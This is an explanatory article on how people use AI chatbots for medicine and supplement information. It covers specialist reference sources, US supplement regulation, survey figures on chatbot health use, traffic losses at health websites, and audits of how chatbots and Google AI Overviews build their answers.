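# Health, medicine and supplement advice from AI chatbots: use, accuracy and safety

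## Specialist health references and general chatbots

Health advice from AI chatbots is the information about symptoms, medicines, hormones and supplements that people get by asking conversational programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Before these programs existed, a person with a question about a medicine could ask a doctor or pharmacist, or check a specialist reference, a site or database that experts in one area write and maintain. Those sources still exist, but chatbots now answer the same questions.

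A woman who takes a prescribed contraceptive pill and has been feeling low might want to know whether she can also take St. John's wort, an herb sold for mood without a prescription. The herb can make the pill less effective, and iMedic's *NIH Office of Dietary Supplements*, an unsigned web guide, lists the same problem for certain antidepressants and some HIV medicines. A few years ago she might have read the leaflet in the pill packet or looked up the herb in a free database. Now she can ask ChatGPT in her own words and get a reply within seconds. People who work in cancer care have the same choice. NCODA's *About Herbs The Role of Herbal Medicine in Cancer Care* (2025), a talk for an oncology association, asked its audience where they usually looked up herbs and supplements. The options were Google, ChatGPT, PubMed (the US government's index of medical papers) and two databases that specialists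 maintain.

The woman's question is about an interaction, which is a change in the effect of one substance caused by taking another. A contraindication is a condition or other treatment that makes a substance unsafe for a particular person. For example, a past blood clot in the leg generally rules out pills that contain estrogen. A regimen is a plan for taking one or more substances, including which ones, how much, how often, for how long and with what checks. An example is one pill a day for 21 days, then seven days without, with a blood pressure reading once a year. If she adds the herb, she has a new regimen, and she needs to know the dose and duration as well as whether the combination is safe.

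### Specialist reference sources

The basic reference for a prescription medicine is its official label, a long document that in the United States the manufacturer drafts and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves along with the drug. It lists doses, contraindications, warnings and known interactions. The evidence comes mostly from the manufacturer's own clinical trials, which FDA staff review. The label doesn't grade that evidence because the FDA has already judged it sufficient by approving the drug. Independent publishers also produce monographs, which are reference entries on single substances. Many British prescribers use the British National Formulary, published jointly by the BMJ Group and the Royal Pharmaceutical Society. Labels for hormonal contraceptives warn about St. John's wort, but most supplements never appear on a drug label.

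The US government's source on supplements is the Office of Dietary Supplements (ODS), part of the National Institutes of Health. Congress established it in the 1994 law that governs supplements. According to its *About ODS* page, its scientists work in fields that include analytical chemistry, epidemiology, clinical nutrition and pharmacognosy, the study of medicines from plants and other natural sources. They publish fact sheets for health professionals and separate versions for consumers in English and Spanish. According to an archived ODS page, the sheets cover health effects, safety, recommended amounts and interactions with medicines. They summarize studies in prose and do not score them.

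Two private databases do score them, by different methods. NatMed Pro, formerly called Natural Medicines, is a subscription service for clinicians. Its researchers, writers and editors are all licensed health professionals, mostly pharmacists and physicians. They first sort each study by type, on a scale from A to D:

| Level | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| A | High-quality randomized trial or high-quality meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of several others) |
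| B | Weaker randomized trial, non-randomized trial, or study that observes groups of patients |
| C | Consensus or expert opinion |
| D | Anecdote, or research on animals or in the test tube |

They then judge how well the researchers conducted each study and whether the studies agree. They use these judgments to assign an effectiveness rating for each use of a product, on a six-level scale from "Effective" to "Ineffective", and a separate safety rating, on a five-level scale from "Likely Safe" to "Unsafe". To be rated "Likely Safe", a product must either have passed a review as strict as the FDA's or have consistent safety results from at least two randomized trials, a meta-analysis, or the monitoring of several hundred patients after sale. One product can have several ratings. It might be "Likely Safe" on the skin and "Possibly Unsafe" by mouth, or "Likely Safe" for short-term use with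 too little data to rate it for longer use. Saying only that a supplement "is safe" leaves out these conditions.

Examine, a website for laypeople and professionals, bases its grades on randomized trials and meta-analyses. According to its user guide, an algorithm combines how often the trials agree about a benefit with how large the change was. NatMed Pro's published criteria do not include the size of the effect. A supplement that reliably lowers cholesterol by a trivial amount could therefore do well on NatMed Pro's scale and poorly on Examine's, so their grades are not equivalent. Both methods differ from GRADE, the most widely used system for rating medical evidence, which expresses how certain one can be of a finding. One factor that lowers certainty in GRADE is publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay unpublished. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* notes that this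 bias is more common when industry has funded most of the studies, which is a concern for supplements because their sellers often pay for the trials.

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York runs a smaller, free database called About Herbs. The center's *About Herbs App* lists 290 entries. A pharmacist and botanicals expert manages the database with help from colleagues at the hospital, according to the center's *About Herbs, Botanicals & Other Products*, and each entry lists traditional uses alongside proven ones, as well as adverse effects and interactions. Speakers described it to NYSCHP, New York's council of health-system pharmacists, as a resource for cancer clinics, where an herb that weakens a treatment can do serious harm. The database now also has a chatbot version.

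People who take hormones also write references for each other. Some transgender people who cannot get a prescription, or whose doctor has little experience with hormones, rely on guides compiled by other transgender people. Bodybuilders have similar guides to testosterone and other anabolic steroids. The writers are often volunteers who use pseudonyms. The more careful guides cite journal papers and discuss target blood levels, while others rely on forum members' reports of their own doses. Few guides formally grade evidence, so readers have to judge each claim by its supporting evidence. The guides also cover regimens that official labels omit, because labels describe only the uses a regulator has approved.

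Who pays for these sources, and how a correction reaches the reader, varies a good deal:

| Source | Who pays | How corrections and new findings get in |
|---|---|---|
| Official drug labels | The manufacturer, which also pays fees to the FDA | The manufacturer submits changes; the FDA can order a new safety warning |
| NIH Office of Dietary Supplements | US taxpayers | Staff revise the fact sheets and date each version |
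| NatMed Pro | Subscribers; no advertising or sponsorship | Editors often add a new interaction or serious harm within 24 hours, and typically a new trial within a week |
| Examine | Customers for its paid plan; no advertisers, donors or sponsors | Staff act on error reports from readers and keep a public log of updates |
| About Herbs | In part, according to NYSCHP, a federal cancer grant, a Rockefeller foundation and a hospital research fund | The pharmacist in charge updates entries continually |
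| Community hormone guides | Volunteers, sometimes with donations | Authors revise after comments from other users |

Most of this information comes from the publishers themselves. NatMed Pro describes its approach as completely objective, which an outsider can't easily test. Examine gives readers somewhat more to judge by. Its *Editorial integrity* says that the public can see every revision of its supplement pages, and that a researcher writes each article and a separate editor and reviewer check it.

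Public funding avoids commercial pressure but exposes a source to political decisions. In October 2026, four supplement trade associations objected to a proposal to move the Office of Dietary Supplements, now a stand-alone office, into the NIH's Office of Nutrition Research, arguing that the move could weaken the office's ability to fulfill its mandate (Sherman, 2026, *Supplement industry urges NIH to preserve ODS independence*). Critics of the industry also value the office. In *ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health* (2026), the American College of Physicians, the largest US medical specialty organization, urged Congress to continue funding it.

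### Large language models and general chatbots

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text which words are likely to come next. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. A general chatbot is a product that a company builds on such a model and does not limit to one subject. Familiar examples are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic and Copilot from Microsoft. The same chatbot can draft a cover letter and discuss St. John's wort, in some cases after searching the web.

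A chatbot composes each reply afresh, so it has no entry on St. John's wort for a pharmacist to review before anyone reads it. Two women who take the same pill and the same herb can get different replies, and rephrasing the question can change the answer. When Examine's staff find a mistake, they fix the page, and later readers get the corrected version. A company that learns of a bad chatbot reply can retrain the model, give it new instructions or replace it, but it has no single page to fix.

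The references describe substances and leave readers to work out how the information applies to them. This weakness helps explain the appeal of chatbots. The woman must find the entry on St. John's wort, recognize her own pill under a heading such as "hormonal contraceptives", and decide whether the warning is serious enough to act on. Examine states that it offers no medical advice or personalized recommendations. A general chatbot will decide for her whether to act on the warning, using whatever details she supplies, even if no clinician is involved.

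### Why supplements are a hard case

US law treats supplements as a kind of food. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 covers products that people swallow and that contain a vitamin, mineral, herb, amino acid or similar ingredient. Companies must prove that a drug is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it, but no such rule applies to supplements. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, the agency has no authority to approve supplements before sale, and firms generally do not have to give it their evidence of safety before or after.

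The main exception is for new ingredients, meaning those not marketed in the United States before October 15, 1994. Unless the ingredient is already in the food supply in chemically unaltered form, the company must notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling the product and explain why it expects the product to be safe. In final guidance on these notices, the agency suggested 25 years as a benchmark for a documented history of safe use, according to Daniells (2026), in *NDI notifications*. Other products don't require this notice, and Cara Welch, an agency official, says in an FDA interview that most products can lawfully reach the market "without FDA even knowing".

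There is no public register of supplements, so nobody has a complete list of those on sale. The American College of Physicians puts the number at up to 100,000, while Duke Medical Center Library reports that the NatMed Pro database covers more than 300,000 supplements and nutritional products. The two counts may cover different things, but without a register it is hard to tell. A person who asks about a particular brand may be asking about a product that no specialist has reviewed.

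The evidence for supplements is also uneven. Doctors recommend folic acid in early pregnancy because it prevents certain birth defects. The American College of Physicians says that companies and researchers have thoroughly tested some supplements, mainly vitamins and minerals, but that many others lack strong scientific support. NatMed Pro reports that relatively few products reach its highest ratings and that data are often missing. Nobody knows the answer to many questions about supplements, so a source that always gives a firm recommendation will sometimes do so without evidence.

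Supplement labels do little to fill the gap. A manufacturer may claim that an herb supports a normal function of the body, such as a healthy mood, but a product sold as a treatment for depression is legally a drug. The manufacturer must have grounds for the mood claim but doesn't need FDA approval, and the label must state that the agency has not evaluated the claim. No law caps the amount of an ingredient in a serving, so the company decides the suggested dose. The label also doesn't have to list the amount of each ingredient in a proprietary blend, a mixture whose recipe the company keeps private.

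A supplement's contents may also differ from its label. The FDA requires manufacturers to follow production standards for identity, purity and strength, but it does not test supplements before sale or routinely analyze them afterwards. In January 2024 a distributor recalled a memory supplement after a testing company reported that it contained only a tenth of its listed ingredient. The American College of Physicians warns of wrong doses, unlisted ingredients and illicit substances. Herbal products can vary even when the manufacturer is honest because, as Memorial Sloan Kettering points out, potency depends on which part of the plant is used and how it is harvested and processed. Two bottles of St. John's wort labeled with the same number of milligrams can therefore differ in strength, and a source that has only the product's name and dose cannot determine how strong a particular bottle is.

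These uncertainties matter because supplements can interact with medicines and interfere with laboratory tests, as the FDA's *Facts about Dietary Supplements* cautions. Biotin, a B vitamin common in hair and nail products, can distort some hormone blood tests, so a person who adjusts a hormone dose based on those results may get the dose wrong.

Even the legal status of an ingredient can change after an article is published. Companies have sold N-acetyl-L-cysteine, or NAC, as a supplement for over 30 years. In March 2022 the FDA concluded that the law's definition of a supplement excluded it. That August the agency announced that it would tolerate most sales, and in November 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a rule to lift the exclusion, after a review that identified no safety concerns. Someone reading an article from the spring of 2022 would learn only that NAC cannot be a supplement.

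The American College of Physicians wants Congress to require FDA approval of supplements before sale, along with a public database of ingredients, research and interactions. Two trade groups, the Natural Products Association and the Council for Responsible Nutrition, replied that existing regulation is sufficient and that prior approval would limit access to products, according to Nutrition Insight's *NPA and CRN reject ACP call for US supplement regulatory overhaul*. There is some agreement on the database. The Council for Responsible Nutrition describes favorably a bill, the Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026, that would make companies send their labels to the FDA for a searchable public list. The FDA would still not have to check the claims on those labels before the products went on sale.

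## How many people ask chatbots about health, and what reference sites have lost

Between a fifth and three fifths of American adults use AI for health information, depending on the poll. The polls all used national samples and took place between October 2025 and July 2026, so most of the spread probably comes from how pollsters worded the question.

### What the pollsters asked

The figure of 34% comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. In June 2026 Pew asked adults whether they ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 51% said they did. It then asked only those people whether they "ever use" chatbots "for the following health and medical reasons" (Pew Research Center, 2026). The eight reasons included working out the cause of symptoms, understanding lab results and getting information about treatments. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From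 Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, count anyone who said yes to at least one reason as a health user.

Eight months earlier, Pew had asked everyone in its sample how often they got health information from each of seven sources (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*). For chatbots, 7% answered often or extremely often, 15% sometimes, 18% rarely and 59% never. By this survey, the share of people who use chatbots for health information is therefore 7%, 22% or 40%, depending on whether "sometimes" and "rarely" count as use.

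The 40% is higher than the 34% that Pew found later, although the share of adults who use chatbots for anything didn't fall (Pew found 49% in February 2026 and 51% in June). The gap is probably because the later survey asked about health only if people had first said they use chatbots. Someone who tried ChatGPT twice last year might pick "rarely" from a list but answer no when asked whether they use a chatbot.

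KFF, a health policy research organization, got results that were even further apart within three months. In its February and March poll, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had turned to AI in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. In May, KFF (2026) asked "how often, if at all," people used AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice". Of those asked, 20% said at least once a week, 9% at least once a month, 31% occasionally and 41% never, so about 60% counted as users. "Occasionally" has no time limit, so anyone who had tried a chatbot once could easily choose it. Without that group, the May figure is 29%, close to the earlier 32%.

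The May question is also the best guide to growth in use, because KFF had asked it in June 2024. Over the two years between the surveys, the share who never use AI for health fell from 63% to 41%, and the share who use it at least monthly rose from 17% to 29%.

The often-quoted "one in four" comes from a Gallup survey for West Health, a nonprofit group. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 25% of adults have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice, which West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) converts into more than 66 million people. Gallup's article gives no time period for the 25%, but AP (2026) reported it as use in the past 30 days. A quarter of adults in a single month would mean much heavier use than KFF's third in a year. Some of Gallup's one in four may never have used a chatbot, because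 Gallup also counts AI built into a web search, such as AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Of the people Gallup asked about their tools, 61% had used a general chatbot and 55% had used AI in a web search.

The lowest number, 8%, comes from a narrower question. In July 2026, YouGov asked people where they had turned first for health information in the previous three months, so someone who searched Google and then took the results to ChatGPT would count under search engines.

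| Source | Dates | Adults surveyed | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | October 20–26, 2025 | 5,111 | Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| Raynes and Maese | October 27–December 22, 2025 | Over 5,500 | Have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February 24–March 2, 2026 | 1,343 | Sought physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
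| KFF | May 7–31, 2026 | 2,480 | Use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least occasionally | About 60% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | Use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| YouGov | July 15–17, 2026 | 2,494 | Turned to AI tools first in the last three months | 8% |

Around three in ten American adults seem to ask AI about health somewhat regularly, and another three in ten or so seem to have done so only occasionally.

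### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI has records of actual conversations, so its figures don't depend on people's memories. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) raised the figure to more than 300 million. Some press reports, such as eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026), mistook the count of people for a count of questions. The number of questions must be far higher, since one person can ask many in a week. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) says that health care makes up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, which amounts to billions of messages each week.

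Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* presents the change from 230 million to 300 million as growth since January. There probably was growth, but its pace is hard to judge because OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still gave 230 million on June 18, five weeks before the higher figure. It seems more likely that OpenAI was repeating an old number than that the count rose by 70 million in five weeks.

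The counts come from OpenAI's own analysis and depend on what it treats as a health question. Its examples range from understanding a lab result to building a healthier routine. In January, when the company wrote about "healthcare" without including wellness, it said one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asked about it, or a little over 200 million people. OpenAI is presumably counting accounts, and some people have two.

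In an OpenAI survey, three in five US adults said they had used AI for their health in the past three months, about twice the share KFF found for a whole year. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes it as a survey of ChatGPT users, which would explain the higher figure, so the result shouldn't be compared with polls of the general public.

None of OpenAI's counts include other chatbots. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that in a US survey from January 2026, 84% of those who used AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini, so many people must have used both.

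### Questions about medicines and supplements

Most polls ask about health in general, and there is less data on medicines. In Pew's June survey, 44% of chatbot users, or 22% of all adults, said they use chatbots to get information about treatments. In KFF's winter poll, 19% of adults said they use AI to understand and compare treatment options. But "treatments" includes surgery and physical therapy as well as medicines.

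Gallup found that 46% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had asked about the side effects of a medication. If those recent users are a quarter of adults, as AP's report implies, then roughly 12% of adults had done so. YouGov also reports 12% for medication side effects, but it is unclear from its write-up whether that is a share of all adults or only of recent AI users. The match with Gallup suggests all adults, though the two surveys cover different periods.

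There is much less data on supplements. Pew's list of eight reasons doesn't include them, and KFF, Gallup and YouGov don't report a separate figure. The figure in circulation is that 51.4% of people often or always use ChatGPT for information about vitamins or dietary supplements. It comes from *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* (Alzahrani, Almarghalani and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 735 adults in Saudi Arabia's western region between July and November 2025. The researchers recruited through X, WhatsApp, LinkedIn, university email lists and community centers, and took whoever responded. Of the sample, 42% were between 18 and 24, and 82% of that age group had used ChatGPT for health.

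It is also unclear whether the 51.4% is a share of all 735 people in the sample or only of the 487 who had ever used ChatGPT for a health purpose. If it is a share of the 487, it means about 250 people, or 34% of the sample. The sample is a young, online group in one region, and the authors warn against treating it as representative of even that region.

The survey is more useful for comparing topics, since the same people answered about all of them. Beauty products came first at 56.9%, followed by vitamins and supplements, cold remedies (42.9%), pain relievers (42.2%) and weight-loss drugs or supplements (40.5%). Sleep aids were at 36.6%. Contraceptives came last at 19.2%, but over a third of the sample were men and more than half were single, so many may have had no reason to ask about them. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that people are readier to rely on ChatGPT where they see little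 risk. If that is right, supplements are a difficult case because they can carry risks people don't expect. St. John's wort, for example, can make the contraceptive pill less effective.

### Why people ask a chatbot

Speed was the most common reason people gave for using AI for health in both the KFF and Pew polls. In KFF's poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health in the past year said that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. In Pew's June survey, 28% of all adults said they use chatbots to get health information quickly. YouGov's respondents most often chose availability at any time as an advantage of AI (37%), though almost as many (33%) saw no advantage in it.

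OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. A clinic that keeps those hours from Monday to Friday is closed for 73% of the week, so conversations spread evenly around the clock would give nearly the same result. People sleep for part of that time, though, so conversations may still tilt somewhat toward evenings and weekends.

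Users with lower incomes are more likely to turn to AI for health advice because of cost. In KFF's poll, 19% of AI health users said a major reason was that they could not afford a provider, rising to 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had turned to AI because they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, and HealthDay (2026) reports from the same survey that 27% did not want to pay for one. The share unable to pay was 32% among households earning under $24,000 and 2% among those earning $180,000 or more.

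Other people could afford care but can't get access to it. KFF found that 18% of users said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, including 38% of users under 30 and 6% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's survey, 16% could not reach a provider, and 21% said a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past.

Embarrassment is harder to measure. Gallup found that 18% of recent users had been too embarrassed to talk to a person. Pew found that 18% of all adults, or about half of those who use chatbots for health, use them to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. The wording may account for much of the difference, since someone can be uncomfortable discussing a sexual side effect without being too embarrassed to raise it with a doctor. In KFF's poll, 36% of users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics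 privately.

Websites are also fast, free and private, so these reasons better explain why people choose a chatbot over a doctor than why they choose one over WebMD. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 59% of people who use major health websites called the information highly convenient to get, compared with 48% of people who use chatbots for health information. Of the website users, 48% rated the information highly accurate, compared with 18% of the chatbot users. Chatbots rated higher on personalization. 23% of their users found the information highly personalized, compared with about one in ten website users, though nearly half of the chatbot users said it was not too personalized or not at all personalized.

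### Whether chatbots have replaced health websites

People's survey answers suggest that most have added chatbots to the health sources they already used. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 60% of adults said they got health information from major health websites at least sometimes, almost three times the share for chatbots, and 73% used three or more of the seven sources Pew asked about. In KFF's winter poll, 80% had asked a health professional in the past year and 68% had used a search engine. YouGov found that more people start with a health website (12%) than with AI (8%).

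But a person who now visits WebMD half as often can still truthfully answer "sometimes", so a drop in visits may not show up in these answers. A site can lose visitors in several ways. Google may rank a page lower, so fewer people see the link. It may keep the ranking the same but put an AI Overview above the link, so people see the link but don't need it. Or people may ask ChatGPT without ever opening Google.

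The evidence is best for AI Overviews. Sistrix, a company that tracks search results, found that across searches on every subject, the share of people who click on the first result drops from 27% to 11% when an overview appears (Tobitt, 2026, *Health coverage is getting killed by Google AI Overviews*, in the trade magazine Press Gazette). Health stands out for how often the overviews appear. In UK data from January to April 2026, Sistrix estimated that articles in the health sections of news brands had an overview above them 72% of the time, compared with 47% for technology and 9% for sport. The 72% is an average of only three titles, The Sun (87%), The Independent (70%) and the Daily Mail (59%), none of which is a medical reference.

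If 72% of health searches show an overview and health readers behave like everyone else, the first result gets clicks from roughly 15% of health searches instead of 27%, a fall of more than 40%. This estimate may be too high, because Google tends to show overviews for questions that a short summary can answer, and people may have clicked less on those anyway. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, an analysis of 300,000 keywords by the search-software company Ahrefs found that the top page's click rate was 34.5% lower when an overview was present. Sistrix put the fall at almost 60%.

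PPC Land reports that WebMD's score on a visibility index, which estimates how prominently a site appears in Google's results rather than how many visitors it gets, fell from over 300 points in mid-2024 to about 170 in January 2026. Healthline's fell from about 250 to about 120. The steepest losses came around December 2025, when Google changed its ranking system, but several of the sites had been slipping since mid-2024, so that change can't be the whole cause.

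Google launched AI Overviews in the United States around the same time, in May 2024. Lily Ray, the search specialist who published the chart, wondered whether the two are connected. Fewer people might engage with the site because overviews answer their questions, and Google's system might then rank it lower for that reason, which would reduce its traffic further. Her guess fits the timing, but Google has not confirmed it.

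Neither click rates nor rankings show how many people ask ChatGPT instead of searching, because those people never run a search. Healthline lost 48% of its UK audience in the year to March 2026, according to the audience-measurement service Ipsos iris, which Tobitt cites. Lower rankings, AI Overviews and a move to chatbots could each produce a drop like that, so the evidence doesn't establish whether ChatGPT contributed.

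These numbers all concern large, general health sites, not Examine, NatMed Pro, sites that publish drug labels or the community hormone guides. Specialist references may have lost fewer readers, because their regular readers go to them directly. They may instead have lost more, because the answer to a narrow factual question, such as whether a herb weakens the pill, is easy to summarize.

### Who pays for the pages that chatbots use

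A chatbot's answer about St. John's wort draws on work that someone paid other people to do. Healthline and WebMD earn much of their money from advertising, which depends on visits. An AI Overview gives readers the substance of an article without the ads beside it. The better the summary, the fewer readers have a reason to click, so AI Overviews reduce the income of the sites they depend on.

How much a specialist reference would suffer from losing readers depends on who funds it. Fewer readers would not directly reduce funding for drug labels or the tax-funded Office of Dietary Supplements, although they could weaken the office's case in a dispute over its future. NatMed Pro's subscribers are clinicians, who need a source they can cite. Examine looks more exposed, because people who would have found the site through a search may now get the gist from Google and never learn about its paid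 plan.

If reference sites lost their income, the independent reviews that rely on readers for money would go first. Government fact sheets and official labels would remain, and so would the pages of supplement companies, which make their money from the product and are happy for a chatbot to repeat their claims. For a supplement with no fact sheet, the seller's page might be most of what is left. This prediction is based on how the sites make money, and none of the traffic figures above show a specialist reference cutting staff or closing.

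Examine and the community hormone guides also rely on readers to point out mistakes. Someone who reads only a chatbot's version of a page is unlikely to notice or report a mistake in the original.

The usual advice to publishers doesn't help drug and supplement references, because their entries are supposed to restate the established consensus and be updated whenever the evidence changes. Barry Adams, a search consultant whom Tobitt quotes, recommends moving away from articles that restate consensus and toward new information, which AI summaries rarely replace. A newspaper can do this, and the publisher People Inc., whose traffic from Google has fallen by 63% in two years, is doing it.

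Reference sites also can't easily keep their work out of Google's AI. In June 2025, a group of independent publishers complained to the European Commission that they could not do so without also losing their place in Google's search results, according to PPC Land. A site that gets most of its new readers through Google would lose more visits by leaving search than it loses to the AI overviews.

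## How a chatbot produces an answer about a dose or a supplement

A combined contraceptive pill contains two hormones, an estrogen and a progestin, which enzymes in the liver and gut break down. St. John's wort contains hyperforin, a compound that makes the body produce more of these enzymes. If a woman takes both, the pill's hormones break down faster, and their levels can fall low enough for her to ovulate. She may bleed between periods, or she may have no warning sign before she becomes pregnant. Taking the two at different times of day doesn't help, because the extra enzymes build up over days and take weeks to fade after she stops the herb.

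A reference entry on St. John's wort lists this interaction for every reader, but a chatbot may not mention it to a woman who asks only whether the herb helps with low mood. Several steps between her question and the reply determine whether the warning appears.

### The wording of the question

The model receives the woman's message, the earlier part of the conversation, and standing instructions from the company that she doesn't see. It has no other information about her unless the product has stored some. If she types "Does St. John's wort help with low mood?", she will get the warning about contraception only if the model brings it up unprompted or asks what else she takes. Jordan Dale, a physician in charge of health AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, says in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) that patients often omit context and that answers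 fall short when they do.

Chatbots also give poor answers to open-ended questions more often than to closed ones. In February 2025 a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok ten questions in each of five subjects, including nutrition, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. ScienceAlert reports that the team judged 32% of the answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed ones. A closed question gives the model a specific claim to check, while an open-ended one, such as which supplements are best for overall health, leaves it to choose the products and the facts. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the gap between the two kinds of question is now more informative than either percentage.

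Answers about amounts and times can conflict even on the same page of search results. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care. On 322 of them, Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, which is a passage copied from a single web page. The two disagreed about a third of the time. They gave different numbers for 34% of questions that began with "how much", "how long" or similar words, and for 57% of "when" questions. Either one number was wrong or each was right only under conditions that the other box left out. A dose is this kind of number, since the right amount depends on the person and the product.

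Slanted wording seems to matter less, at least on Google. Hu and colleagues phrased each of 118 questions positively, neutrally and negatively (asking whether something is safe or unsafe, for instance) and found no significant link between the slant of the question and the slant of the overview.

### Memory and connected health records

If the woman leaves out a fact, ChatGPT may find it in stored information. It can keep notes from earlier conversations, and since July 2026 users in the United States have also been able to connect Apple Health, as well as medical records from supported hospital systems and two private health companies. OpenAI first offered this to a small group in January, in a separate space with its own memories. People with access had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, so the July version, Health in ChatGPT, can use connected records in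 any conversation. OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks permission each time by default, and that users can choose to always allow access.

With her records connected, the woman could ask about low mood, and ChatGPT could find her prescription for the pill and add the warning. This improves on a plain chatbot or a reference page because she doesn't need to know that the pill is relevant. The records would help less if she asked only about the pill, because she bought the herb in a shop and it is probably missing from her hospital's records.

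The records may also be out of date. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after a person stops taking it, and asks users to correct the list and check important details against the original source. If the woman has stopped taking the pill but her record still lists it, she gets a needless warning. A missing entry is more dangerous. If she gets her pill from an online service that doesn't share records with her hospital, a model that treats the hospital's list as complete might leave out the warning. An old entry for a hormone or a heart medicine could also cause the model to use the wrong dose in its calculation.

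Old facts can also remain after a correction. When a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any data already in a conversation stays there until the user deletes that conversation. ChatGPT can form memories from health conversations, though not directly from the records. OpenAI says physicians tested the feature before release, but its announcement gives no figure for how often outdated or missing entries lead to bad advice.

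Such tools also carry a privacy risk. Benton notes that they fall outside HIPAA, the US law that limits what hospitals and insurers may do with patient records. OpenAI says it does not use connected records to train its main models or target advertisements.

### Recalling an answer or searching for one

The model next either writes from what it learned in training or runs a web search. Training stores patterns from text in billions of numbers, called weights, and the model can often use them to reproduce a widely repeated fact. Many documents describe the interaction between St. John's wort and birth control pills, so a current model can probably state it without searching. Recall is less reliable for an obscure product, and it can't include anything published after the training data ends. For example, a model whose training data ended in the summer of 2026 couldn't describe the FDA's November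 proposal on NAC without searching.

The alternative is retrieval, in which the chatbot searches for documents and uses them to write its answer. Most consumer products search the open web, though some search only a curated database. AI Overviews combine retrieval with Gemini, so they are a good case for examining whether the documents improve the answer.

In the largest test of whether retrieved pages improve the answers, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) sent Google 3,611 questions between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with scoring criteria by physicians. Google returned an AI overview for 96.4% of them. The 327 overviews that cited no source did about as well on accuracy and completeness as the others (40.4% of the available points against 39.2%), which suggests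 that the retrieved pages contributed little.

Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations: the pages may be too outdated or too far from medical consensus to help, Gemini may rely mostly on its weights, or the system may write the answer first and then find links to match it. They can't distinguish between these with their data. If either of the last two is right, a reader could learn little from a link about where the answer came from.

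Overviews without sources were most common on questions where an error could do the most harm. They made up 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions and 6.4% on low-risk ones. They also followed longer questions, averaging 74 words, compared with 41 for overviews with sources. A woman who carefully describes her pill, dose and medical history may therefore get a more relevant answer but no links to check. For short single questions, which are closer to what people usually type into Google, 5.8% of overviews lacked sources.

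### Choosing the pages

When a chatbot searches the web, it turns the question into search terms and uses a few of the pages it gets back. A search for "St. John's wort low mood" is likely to bring up shops and wellness sites. Adding "birth control pill" should favor pages about how the two interact. If the user leaves a fact like this out of the question, the search can miss it too, and the chatbot may not read any page that mentions it.

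Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews with sources cited an average of 8.5, but included only 44% of the top five ordinary results for the same question. The overviews leaned toward commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results leaned toward hospitals and government agencies. The overviews' sources also scored slightly lower on four of six credibility measures, such as whether a reader can identify a qualified author or reviewer.

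Hu and colleagues' findings were more favorable to Google: among the most frequently cited sites, low-credibility ones such as social media and online shops supplied 17% of the overviews' sources but 35% of the ordinary results. The two findings are compatible because Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with the top five results, whereas Hu and colleagues used the whole first page. Overviews may draw on better sites than the first page as a whole but slightly worse ones than the top five results.

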